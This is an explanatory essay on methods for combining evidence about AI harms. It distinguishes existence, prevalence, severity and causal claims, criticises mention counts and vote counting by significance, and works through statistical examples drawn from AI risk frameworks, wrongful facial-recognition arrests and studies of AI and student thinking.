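# How to combine evidence about AI harms without counting papers or repeating citations

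## Four different claims about an AI harm

Evidence synthesis means combining many sources into one answer to a question. Medical researchers have developed methods for it over several decades. People who write about the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to combine sources, including laboratory tests, court filings, company statistics, surveys and newspaper reports, to tell a minister or a regulator how serious a problem is. A common shortcut is to count papers and write a sentence in the brief such as "many studies document harm X".

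A statement about an AI harm could mean that the harm has happened, that it is common, that it is severe, or that AI caused it. Good evidence for one of these claims can be nearly worthless for another, and writers easily confuse them. A report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, states that wider AI use has brought a surge in harm incidents, "suggesting that current approaches to harm prevention may be falling short". But the number of incidents alone cannot show whether AI has become more dangerous to use. If wider use explains the surge, each use may be no more dangerous than before, or may be safer.

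### The four claims

An existence claim is the claim that an AI harm has happened at least once, so one well-documented case is enough to support it. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines an AI harm as physical, psychological or other consequential damage resulting from the use or misuse of AI systems. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler name fourteen people whom US police wrongfully arrested after facial recognition software falsely matched their faces to a suspect's. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has a side in this dispute (it sued the Detroit police over one of the arrests), but anyone can check the names, dates and places they give.

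A prevalence claim is about how common the harm is among the people, uses or decisions exposed to it. It needs a count of cases and a count of opportunities for the harm to occur. The list of arrests does not include the number of face searches police ran, so it cannot give a rate. The cases are probably incomplete as well. *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, cites a Washington Post figure of at least eight arrests and adds that limited disclosure requirements leave the full extent unknown. The difference between that figure and the fourteen cases on Yu and Wessler's list does not measure growth, because Kimberlee Williams, whose case brought the list to fourteen, was in custody as early as June 2021.

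Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template for making such a question precise: how many events of this kind occur per period among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm? For the arrests, the question might be how many people US police wrongfully arrest each year among those whose photographs a face search returns to them as possible matches. In medicine, Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*, rank types of evidence separately for each kind of question. For "How common is the problem?", which has the same form, they put local, current random-sample surveys or censuses at the top and case series at the bottom.

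A severity claim is about how bad the harm is when it occurs. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail on Maryland warrants and lost her job. Her case shows the severity of one wrongful arrest, but a claim about wrongful arrests in general requires outcomes from a representative sample, including any that ended after an hour at the police station. Newspapers are least likely to report those brief cases. Mengesha and colleagues similarly note that incident databases built from news over-represent acute and dramatic events.

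A causal claim says that the harm would not have happened, or would have been rarer or milder, without the AI system. This is harder to assess for the arrests. The OECD monitor's stated reason for listing them is that errors in the software "directly caused" the detentions, but the same entry records that police relied on the software without verifying alibis. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, emphasizes that officers treated candidate matches as probable cause (the legal threshold for an arrest) when they should have treated them as leads. Both accounts fit Williams's case. Without the false match, Maryland detectives would have had no evident reason to look at a woman in Oklahoma, but the match probably would not have led to her arrest if they had checked where she was. Anyone who writes "AI caused it" should therefore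 say whether they are comparing what happened with no face search at all or with a face search that officers then investigate properly.

Sometimes the prevalence of a harm can be estimated while its cause remains unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, sets this beside the company's figure of 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill anyway, since psychosis and mania occur in any large population, and the clinical literature does not yet separate them from the rest. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who developed delusions while using a chatbot. They consider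 it unclear to what extent the cases reported in the media are new illness or a worsening of existing illness.

Careful assessments state these claims separately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the occurrence of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity as limited. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public institutions should neither dismiss a harm because the datasets are incomplete nor overstate their certainty.

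### Kinds of evidence

Reviews of AI harms draw on eight main kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Tests of models | What a system can do, or tends to do, under the conditions of the test |
| Experiments with people | Whether using a system changes an outcome, for the people and setting studied |
| Surveys | How common a use, experience or belief is, if the sample represents the population |
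| Case reports | That something happened at least once, often with detail on how |
| Incident records | Which harms have come to public notice, and a minimum number of cases |
| Usage data from companies | How often something occurs among a product's users, as the company defines and detects it |
| Models of risk | What would follow if the stated assumptions held |
| Expert judgment | A plausible range where measurements are missing, and how far experts disagree |

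The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. An AI tutor that could give direct answers improved students' practice scores, but once they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower on examinations than students who had not used AI tools. The comparison group makes this good evidence that using the tutor caused the lower scores, but the experiment did not measure how many schools use such a tutor.

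In the other finding, Bank of Korea researchers counted 285,000 fewer employed people aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than in June 2022. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs. The counts come from administrative records, so the size of the change is well established, but the Bank could not separate AI's effect from other influences such as changes in hiring.

A model's failure rate in a test can differ from its failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that its updated model gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company picked those conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The result therefore does not show that the chatbot fails 9% of the distressed people who write to it. A test can also understate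 how often a model fails in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world.

A case report can give strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, which leaves little doubt that he had bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the chat log and concede that they will never know what he read. Their account of ChatGPT's role is still plausible, because when they asked an older version a similar question, its answer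 included bromide and no specific health warning.

Surveys often measure exposure to a possible harm but not the harm itself. For example, a survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. This figure measures exposure, and some of those people may well have benefited.

For harms that have not happened yet, there are no cases to count. Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence on risks from future AI capabilities relies on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Expert judgment can also fill gaps in data on present harms, but Mengesha and colleagues use it only when public data cannot support even a rough estimate. They give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. Certainty ratings address how much confidence a whole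 body of such evidence deserves.

### Terms for reading a study

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is. Examples include the 17% drop in examination scores, a difference between two risks, and a correlation. When studies use different scales, researchers need a common unit to compare results. They often use the standardized mean difference, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores).

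Viechtbauer, in *An introduction to meta-analysis*, calculates the standardized mean difference, *d*, for a 1968 school experiment. Researchers picked children at random and identified them as likely to bloom intellectually, to see whether the expectation alone would raise their scores. The "bloomers" gained 12.22 IQ points and the other children 8.42. The standard deviation was about 12.8, so *d* = (12.22 − 8.42) / 12.8 ≈ 0.30.

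An estimate from a few hundred children could be off by chance, and a confidence interval expresses by how much. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For *d* the approximate interval is

*d* ± 1.96 × √*v*, where *v* = 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + *d*² / (2(*n*₁ + *n*₂))

and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 65 bloomers and 255 other children, *v* is 0.019 and the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.57. The true effect could be trivial or quite large.

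By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. This nearly always means that the 95% interval excludes zero, as it narrowly does here. If the researchers had found the same *d* of 0.30 with only 25 children in each group, the interval would have run from −0.26 to 0.86, and the result would not have been significant. As Viechtbauer puts it, a significance test reflects the size of the effect multiplied by the size of the study.

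Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. With 25 children per group and a true *d* of 0.30, power is only about 18%. Reaching the customary 80% takes roughly 175 children per group. More than four in five of the small studies would miss the real effect, so vote counting, which tallies significant results against the rest, can be badly wrong.

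A systematic review uses explicit, repeatable methods to find, appraise and combine all the relevant studies on a specific question, to limit bias. It does not have to include statistics. In a narrative review, by contrast, an expert reads widely and writes down the conclusions that seem to follow.

### The likelihood ratio

Significance and power apply to studies with samples, whereas a likelihood ratio applies to any evidence, including a court record or a leaked memo. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The odds of the claim after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

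OpenAI compares its search for rare conversations about suicide or psychosis to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose the test flags 99% of the people who have the disease and 1% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, which is strong evidence. But the odds of having the disease were 1 to 9,999 before the test, and multiplying by 99 raises them only to about 1 to 101, so a person who tests positive is still very probably healthy.

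The same arithmetic shows why a single wrongful arrest proves the existence claim but provides almost no evidence about prevalence. In an invented example, police run a million face searches, and each wrongful arrest has a 30% chance of becoming public. If one search in 1,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, there are about 1,000 such arrests, and at least one public case is practically certain. If the rate is one in 100,000, there are about ten, and the probability of at least one public case is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is therefore 1 / 0.97, about 1.03. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before learning of a case should still think them almost equally likely. A count of fourteen cases could distinguish the rates much better, but only if we also knew how many searches police had run and what share of wrongful arrests becomes public.

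## What it shows that many documents mention a harm

A mention count is the number of documents that name a harm, whether or not they contain any data on it. The case report on bromide poisoning adds one to the count for dangerous medical advice from chatbots, and so does a list of AI risks that includes "harmful medical advice" in half a line. The case report drew on a blood test, while the list may have been written without any particular case in mind.

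The number of studies with data is usually much smaller than the number of documents that mention a harm. In an invented example, suppose a search for chatbot-related delusions finds 40 documents: 24 general lists of AI risks, ten opinion pieces, four case reports and two surveys of users. Only the six case reports and surveys report observations, and only the surveys could provide any evidence about prevalence. Citing all 40 as publications that document the harm would overstate the evidence by 34 publications.

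### What the AI Risk Repository counts

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 74 frameworks, taxonomies and other structured lists of AI risks. They copied out the 1,725 risk categories they found and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Among the domains, the failures and limitations of AI systems themselves appear in 78% of the frameworks, and socioeconomic and environmental harm appears in 77%. Only five frameworks (7%) mention multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, and only two (3%) mention the welfare of AI systems.

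The figure of 1,725 counts the same risk again each time another framework lists it, because Slattery and colleagues kept each framework's categories as written. They at one point call the entries "distinct risks", which makes the figure easy to misread. About 40 frameworks mention the leaking or inferring of private information, for example, so that risk accounts for about 40 entries or more.

The team excluded documents that covered only one category of risk, one sector or one tool, and documents that only discussed other people's frameworks. This was sensible because they wanted broad classifications from their original sources. But the same rules exclude most studies that would measure a harm, such as an audit of one hiring tool or a study of wrongful arrests in one country. The share for a subdomain is therefore the proportion of general lists that include it.

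Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". The frameworks they reviewed place 62% of risks after an AI system's deployment and only 13% before it, but the team declines to call this the wrong balance because the right one would depend on evidence about frequency and severity. Their conclusion is less careful. It describes the 1,725 risks as "the empirical foundation for projecting AI's future trajectories", although such projections would need the likelihoods that the database lacks.

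Even as a measure of attention, the result depends on whether one counts frameworks or entries. Competitive dynamics (AI developers or states racing one another and cutting corners on safety) appear in 21% of the frameworks but make up 1% of the entries. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of the frameworks and make up 3% of the entries. Competitive dynamics therefore get three times as much attention as multi-agent risks when counting frameworks, but a third as much when counting entries. One of the five documents on multi-agent risks covers no other subdomain, and a document like that can supply many entries by itself.

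### Mentions beside severity ratings

If mention counts tracked danger, the most mentioned risks should also be the ones experts rate most severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison because its panel of 272 experts rated the repository's 24 subdomains. The table lists the five risks the panel rated most severe and one it ranked near the bottom.

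| Subdomain | Share of frameworks that mention it | Rank by mentions (of 24) | Rank by severity (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 19 | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 20 | 2 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 2 | 3 |
| Power centralization | 41% | 8 | 4 |
| False information | 37% | 10 (tied) | 5 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 14 (tied) | 20 |

The two risks ranked highest for severity are near the bottom for mentions. Discrimination is the most mentioned subdomain, at 63%, but it is not among the panel's top five for severity. Of the five subdomains that more than half the frameworks mention, only weapons and cyberattacks made that top five. The order within the top five means little, since the scores run only from 3.49 to 3.44 on a five-point scale. These six rows show that a risk can rank very differently on the two lists, but not how well the lists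 agree across all 24 subdomains.

Part of the gap comes from how the coders drew the boundaries between subdomains. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system can do, regardless of who or what triggers it. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, but the repository's coders had to choose one subdomain for each entry. If we merge the two, 49 of the 72 frameworks with codable risks (68%) mention the combined subdomain, which would put it ahead of discrimination. A risk can therefore move from nineteenth place to first even if the documents stay the same.

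Competitive dynamics probably rank low for a different reason. A race between companies makes other harms more likely but harms nobody directly, so an author listing harms may leave it out. Slattery and colleagues built their domains from a widely cited 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, and competitive dynamics were among the most common risks that did not fit into it.

The left-hand figures count documents, and the severity ranks summarize what experts believe about harm up to 2030, so neither column measures prevalence. Saeri and colleagues warn that these beliefs are not calibrated real-world frequencies. Only 37% of the frameworks mention false information, yet anyone who uses chatbots regularly has probably encountered some. Prevalence is hard even to define for power centralization, because it happens to a whole society and there is no obvious number of people or decisions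 to divide by.

### Developers, researchers and incident records

Who is writing also affects which harms get mentioned. The *AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers name in model cards on Hugging Face with the risks in researchers' frameworks and the harms in recorded incidents. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models, and a model card is the description that accompanies a model. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, while researchers gave more space to broad effects on society. Both groups wrote little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident records.

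Each of the three groups mentions the harms it is in a position to see, so none of their rankings should be treated as the true one. Developers know their model's faults from testing it, but often don't know who will download it or why. Researchers who write general frameworks look for categories, and large social changes make good categories. Incident records depend on someone noticing a harm and reporting it, which is more likely when a victim has lost money than when a model has slightly lowered thousands of people's chances of a loan. If a reviewer pooled the three collections and counted mentions, the totals would mostly reflect which group had written the most documents.

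### Does expert attention track danger?

There is still a reasonable argument for taking mention counts seriously. People who cite them rarely spell it out, but it would go like this:

1. Experts write about the harms that worry them.
2. Experts worry more about the harms that are more dangerous.
3. Therefore, the harms that most experts write about are the most dangerous.

The likelihood ratio measures how many times likelier an author is to name a harm if it is serious than if it is minor. If the author would have named it in either case, the ratio is 1 and the mention is no evidence of how serious the harm is.

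Worry only partly explains which harms experts include in their frameworks. Many aim to be complete. Slattery and colleagues observe that many taxonomies put comprehensiveness ahead of keeping their categories separate, and an author with that aim will include discrimination whether or not they worry about it. Others write about a risk because it is their subject. One document in the repository is a survey of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It covers AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and would have done so however likely the danger seemed to its writers, so the likelihood ratio of that mention is about 1.

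Experts also worry about some risks that few frameworks mention. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick the three risks that concerned them most, 21.6% chose the loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts. It tied for fourth among the 24 risks, but only 16% of the frameworks mention it, which puts it near the bottom by that measure. This mismatch is large, though we should expect some difference because the panelists and framework writers are mostly different people writing at different times.

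The panel's ratings also give mixed support to the claim that people worry more about more dangerous harms. Weapons, cyberattacks and power centralization ranked near the top for both concern and severity, but overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their own field especially salient, or may care about harms that the severity scale does not capture well. If the second explanation is right, the experts' concern could be a better guide to danger than their severity ratings. The data do not show which explanation is right, so we cannot assume that concern measures danger.

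Some invented numbers show what happens when both claims are partly true. Suppose that a serious harm worries 80% of experts and a minor one worries 40%. If we could observe worry directly, one worried expert would give a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. But we only see what experts write. Suppose that worried authors list the harm 90% of the time, and that authors who are not worried list it 70% of the time, for the sake of completeness. Then

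P(mention if serious) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

P(mention if minor) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78

and the likelihood ratio of a mention is 0.86 / 0.78, about 1.10. Most of the information in the worry has gone. If unworried authors never listed the harm, the ratio would be back at 2, and if they listed it as often as the worried ones, it would be exactly 1. So the main thing to ask about a mention is how likely it was to come from someone who was not worried.

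Ten such mentions would multiply the odds that the harm is serious by about 2.7. This assumes that the ten authors decided independently what to include, which is doubtful when frameworks borrow from one another. It also ignores the documents that leave the harm out. With these numbers, the likelihood ratio of an omission is 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64, so a single omission cancels between four and five mentions. When nearly every document lists a harm as a matter of course, an omission is more informative than a mention.

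The reverse holds for a risk that hardly anyone lists. Suppose that 4% of frameworks would mention AI welfare if it were a serious problem and 2% would if it were not. Each mention then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each omission a ratio of 0.96 / 0.98, which is barely below 1. Two mentions and 70 omissions, as in the repository, give

2² × (0.96 / 0.98)⁷⁰ ≈ 0.94

which leaves the odds almost where they were. Someone who dismisses AI welfare because only 3% of frameworks mention it is making the same mistake as someone who thinks that discrimination must be the worst risk because 63% do.

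Some mentions are much stronger evidence than most. A developer has a commercial reason not to disclose that its model leaks private data, so it would be unlikely to admit this in a model card if it were false. An author who changes their mind and adds a risk to a list that previously left it out has probably seen something new. These mentions are informative because of who wrote them and why, which a count doesn't include. It is usually better to read the three or four most surprising mentions closely than to count all of them.

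### What mention counts are good for

Mention counts measure attention, which reviewers sometimes need to know. The median framework in the repository covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. A company or regulator that adopts a single framework as its checklist will therefore probably miss most of the subdomains. This conclusion requires no assumption about which risks are dangerous.

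Counts can also show shifts in attention. All five frameworks that mention multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025. When few documents mention a risk, the reason may only be that most were written before it became a concern, so a reviewer should check the dates before treating the low share as a judgment that the risk is small.

The documents behind a count also help a reviewer plan a search. Authors use "privacy" to discuss both models that leak their training data and freedom from government surveillance, so a search for that word alone will mix two separate literatures. Sorting the mentions by meaning first makes it much easier to find studies with data on either topic.

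A gap in attention is a reason to look for evidence about a risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is large. Writers sometimes treat a high count as proof that a harm is serious and a low count as proof that people are neglecting a serious harm. By that reasoning, any count would be cause for alarm. Arguing that a risk deserves more attention requires some other reason to think it matters. The high severity rating for dangerous capabilities is one such reason, though it rests on expert judgment. A brief can safely report the count if it says what was counted. For example, "26% of general AI risk frameworks list dangerous capabilities" is accurate, but it does not imply that dangerous capabilities are a rare problem.

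## Why counting significant results misleads

Even after a reviewer sets aside documents that only mention a harm, the remaining studies, which have data, often disagree. A simple way to settle the disagreement is vote counting by significance, in which the reviewer sorts the studies into three groups (significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant) and accepts the result of the largest group. Suppose 12 studies find that students who use a chatbot think significantly less critically than other students, and 28 find no significant difference. The reviewer would conclude that chatbots do not affect critical thinking. But 12 significant results out of 40 are about what we should expect if the harm is real and the studies are small.

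Light and Smith (1971) described the method in *Accumulating evidence*, an article on how to resolve contradictions among studies, and already wanted to replace it. According to Thacker (1988), they proposed looking at natural clusters such as classrooms or neighbourhoods, and combining the data only if researchers could explain why the clusters differed. Cook and Leviton (1980) describe the counting step as a "box count", in which the fullest box is "voted" the winner. In the same year, the statisticians Hedges and Olkin described its flaws in *Vote counting methods in research synthesis*.

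People still count votes, often without noticing. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call counting by significance "unacceptable" in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical treatments. They point out that a reviewer who writes "most studies found" or "3 of 10 studies" has also counted votes, usually without saying what a study had to show to count in favor.

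### More studies can make the answer worse

Suppose that a harm is real and that *k* independent studies each have power *p* to detect it. The number of significant studies, *X*, then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *k* tosses of a biased coin:

P(*X* = *x*) = C(*k*, *x*) × *p*ˣ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ˣ

where C(*k*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* studies out of *k*. The share of studies that are significant has an average of *p* and a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). As *k* grows, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero and the share settles ever closer to *p*. If *p* is below one half, the chance that most studies are significant therefore falls towards zero. Viechtbauer, who credits the result to later work by Hedges and Olkin, puts it as a failure to find a true effect as the number of studies goes to infinity.

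Take a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations and studies with 50 people per group. The standard error of each estimate is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so a study is significant if its estimate exceeds 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.392. The estimates scatter around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives

power = P(*Z* > (0.392 − 0.3) / 0.2) = P(*Z* > 0.46) ≈ 0.32

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. With ten such studies, a majority means at least six, and the binomial formula puts the chance of that at about 7%. The table shows what happens as studies accumulate, with a power of 60% for comparison.

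| Number of studies | Chance that most are significant, power 32% | Chance that most are significant, power 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 63% |
| 20 | 3% | 76% |
| 40 | 0.6% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 97% |

Averaging the same ten studies usually gives a clear answer. The standard error of the average is 0.2 / √10, or about 0.063, so a typical pooled estimate would be 0.30 with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.42. The chance that the pooled result is significant is over 99%. (This assumes that all ten studies estimate the same true effect. Pooling takes more care when they don't.)

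Requiring only a third of studies to be significant, instead of half, would not fix vote counting. At 32% power, the share of significant studies would still settle just below the threshold. Whatever threshold the reviewer chooses, if the studies' power is below it, adding more studies makes the wrong conclusion more likely. For an effect of 0.3, a study needs about 85 people per group to reach even 50% power. McKenzie and Brennan cite a 1998 analysis by Hedges and Vevea showing that the power of vote counting tends to zero unless the studies are large and the effects at least moderate.

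This error favours anyone who wants to deny that an AI product does harm. A company could truthfully keep saying that most studies find no significant harm, no matter how many small studies were published.

### Small studies can outvote a large one

Vote counting can also make an effect appear where there is probably none. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online statistics textbook, gives an example in which two small studies, with 50 participants between them, find significant effects, and a third study, with 550 participants, finds an effect close to zero. The vote is two to one in favour of an effect, although 92% of the participants were in the third study.

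To put numbers on this, suppose that the small studies had 25 people each and both found an effect of 0.9, while the large one found exactly zero. Weighting by the number of participants gives

(25 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.9 + 550 × 0) / 600 = 0.075

with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.24. The true effect could well be zero, and is unlikely to be anywhere near 0.9.

If there is no effect, each study has a 2.5% chance of a significant positive result, and the chance that at least two of three studies have one is about 0.2%. That outcome becomes far more likely among published studies if researchers run many small studies and publish only those with significant positive results.

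Significant results from small studies also exaggerate real effects. In the earlier example, the true effect was 0.3, but an estimate had to exceed 0.392 to be significant. Every significant study therefore overstated the effect, and their estimates would average about 0.52. A reviewer who counts these studies and then quotes their estimates as the size of the harm would overstate it by nearly three quarters.

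### What a vote leaves out

The same textbook section describes three studies of ibuprofen and depressive symptoms. All of them find that ibuprofen reduces symptoms by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, but only the largest study's result is significant, so a vote count favors "no effect" by two to one. One of the nonsignificant studies even has a larger estimate than the significant one. Three similar estimates should make us more confident than one, but a vote count treats the two smaller studies as evidence against an effect.

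Treating "not significant" as "no effect" is a mistake because small studies often miss real effects. Coryn and Hobson (2013), in *Vote Counting, The Sign Test, Power, Publication Bias, and Outliers*, observe that statistical power is low in most social research. To show that a harm is absent or trivial, a study has to rule out effects large enough to matter. The study of 550 people does this fairly well because its interval runs only from about −0.17 to 0.17.

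Counting votes also leaves out the size of each effect. Suppose a company tests a new chatbot feature on 200,000 students, half of whom get it, and finds that it lowers their test scores by 0.02 standard deviations. The standard error is about 0.0045, so the result is highly significant and counts as one vote for harm, the same as a study that finds a loss of half a standard deviation. Companies with AI products can easily run experiments this large, so significant but tiny effects will probably become common in this literature.

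### Counting directions instead

There is a better kind of vote count, which ignores significance and asks only which side of zero each estimate falls on. If an AI tool has no effect, a study is equally likely to land on either side, so the directions behave like tosses of a fair coin. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if there is no effect. For *n* studies, of which *m* are on the less common side, this P-value is

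P = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ

McKenzie and Brennan work through an invented review of midwife-led care in which 10 of 12 trials favour it on mothers' satisfaction. With *n* = 12 and *m* = 2, P = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 = 0.039, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Only four of the 12 trials are significant on their own, so counting significant results would have given eight votes to four for "no effect".

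The sign test also does well on the earlier example, with a true effect of 0.3 and 50 people per group. Each study has a 93% chance of pointing the right way, so a sign test on ten studies would detect the effect about 86% of the time. That is worse than pooling but far better than the 7% from requiring most studies to be significant. Adding studies makes the sign test more likely to detect the effect, because the share of studies pointing the right way settles above one half.

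Counting how many studies point in each direction still ignores the sizes of the effects and the studies. Imagine that an AI tutor raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations in seven schools and lowers them by 0.6 in three. The count favours the tutor seven to three, but the average effect is a loss of 0.11 standard deviations. In McKenzie and Brennan's example, 83% of trials favour midwife-led care, which readers could easily mistake for the share of mothers who prefer it. That percentage is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 55% to 95%.

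The blog post *Vote Counting Is Dead (Except When It Isn’t)* simulates 30 studies whose true effects average 0.3 but vary widely. Eighteen estimates are positive and only eight are significant, so one reviewer could write that most studies suggest a positive effect, and another that most found no significant effect. A sign test on 18 out of 30 gives P ≈ 0.36, so the positive majority is also weak evidence. The pooled estimate is 0.23, with an interval from just below zero to 0.47. The post concludes that "the effect exists", which its author knows from programming the simulation, but a reviewer with only those 30 studies could not be sure.

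McKenzie and Brennan accept counting studies by direction of effect when the studies report only the direction, or when their measures are too inconsistent to put on one scale. The reviewer must classify each study by direction alone, without inventing rules such as calling any change above 10% an effect. The review should also name the method and its limits, and show any available effect sizes beside the count. Each study may contribute only one result. In McKenzie and Brennan's example, 15 trials report 32 measures of satisfaction, and one trial reports 11 of them, so it would be counted 11 times without this rule.

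Coryn and Hobson would also allow the sign test when studies are too diverse for a meaningful average, provided that the direction of the effect still means something. McKenzie and Brennan are more sceptical, because diversity is as much a problem for other ways of combining studies as for averaging. They seem to be right about most cases. If essay marks and memory tests are too different to average, it is hard to say what we learn from seven out of ten results going up.

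### When studies report nothing else

The best argument for vote counting is that some studies include too little data for a reviewer to use any other method. An article may report only that two groups "did not differ significantly", with no averages or standard deviations. Leaving such studies out wastes information and could bias the review, since researchers probably give fewer details about results that disappointed them.

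Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, agree that the conventional method deserves to be called "crude, flawed, and worthless", but defend more sophisticated versions. These use the count to estimate an effect size. In the example of the 40 chatbot studies, suppose that each had 50 students per group. If 30% of them are significant, their power is probably around 30%, and we can work backwards to the effect that would give this power:

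*d* = (1.96 − 0.52) × 0.2 ≈ 0.29

where 0.52 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 30% of the time. Allowing for chance in the count, the plausible range is roughly 0.21 to 0.37. The same 12 votes out of 40 that seemed to clear chatbots are therefore fairly strong evidence of a harm. This assumes that the true effect is similar across the studies and that the reviewer has found all of them, including the unpublished ones.

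Even so, Bushman and Wang insist that vote counting should never replace effect sizes. They advise reviewers to calculate an effect size for every study that permits it, use vote counting for the rest, and combine the two estimates. Reviewers should use a vote count alone only if none of the studies gives enough information to calculate an effect size. They can often avoid this by working out the effect from other statistics in the article or by asking the researchers for their data.

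### A tally of studies on AI and thinking

*Amplifier or substitute?* (Alubthane, 2026) reviewed 89 journal articles on generative AI and the thinking skills of university students. It classified the effects as positive in 36 articles (40%), mixed or conditional in 21 and negative in 15. The remaining 17 did not directly measure an effect. Alubthane decided against a meta-analysis because the studies used different tests and rarely reported standardized effect sizes. Counting the directions of effects can be acceptable in those circumstances, but this count does not meet the other conditions.

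The tally combines very different kinds of studies. The 89 articles include experiments, surveys, interviews and two reviews, and 13 of them studied teachers or other educators. Alubthane gives no rule for what made an effect "positive", so it could be a significant test result, a higher average or a favourable opinion. One randomized experiment found that solution quality improved by 0.69 standard deviations, but it counts no more than a set of interviews. Alubthane worked alone and could see only the abstracts of some articles.

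The search also affected the result because it required terms for critical thinking, creative thinking and problem-solving together, so it could easily miss a study of critical thinking alone. The 40% figure depends on the denominator, and rises to 50% if we count only the 72 articles that reported an effect.

A sign test on the 36 positive and 15 negative articles would give P ≈ 0.005, but that would not show that AI improves thinking. The test would drop the 21 mixed articles, where AI may have helped one skill and harmed another, and would treat opinions and measurements alike. The count supports only the much narrower claim that, among the 89 articles Alubthane selected, more reported a positive effect on thinking skills than a negative one, and a substantial number reported each. It does not show that AI helps 40% of students, or that the effect is usually positive.

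Alubthane calls over-reliance on AI the most prevalent cognitive risk because 30 of the articles (34%) report it, but the share of students who rely too much on AI could be much higher or lower. The review's main conclusion is that AI strengthens thinking when teachers structure its use and replaces thinking when they do not. This may be true, but we cannot test it with the review's counts, because the review totals teaching strategies and effects separately, without showing how many of the structured courses had positive results.

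A review that estimates effect sizes can show how large an effect is, as well as its direction. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2025) pooled 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, some of them in schools, and found an average gain of 0.61 standard deviations. The gain was 0.86 for students who were good at regulating their own learning and 0.28 for those who were not. A tally would record both as positive. The pooled figure has problems of its own, since the results varied widely between studies.

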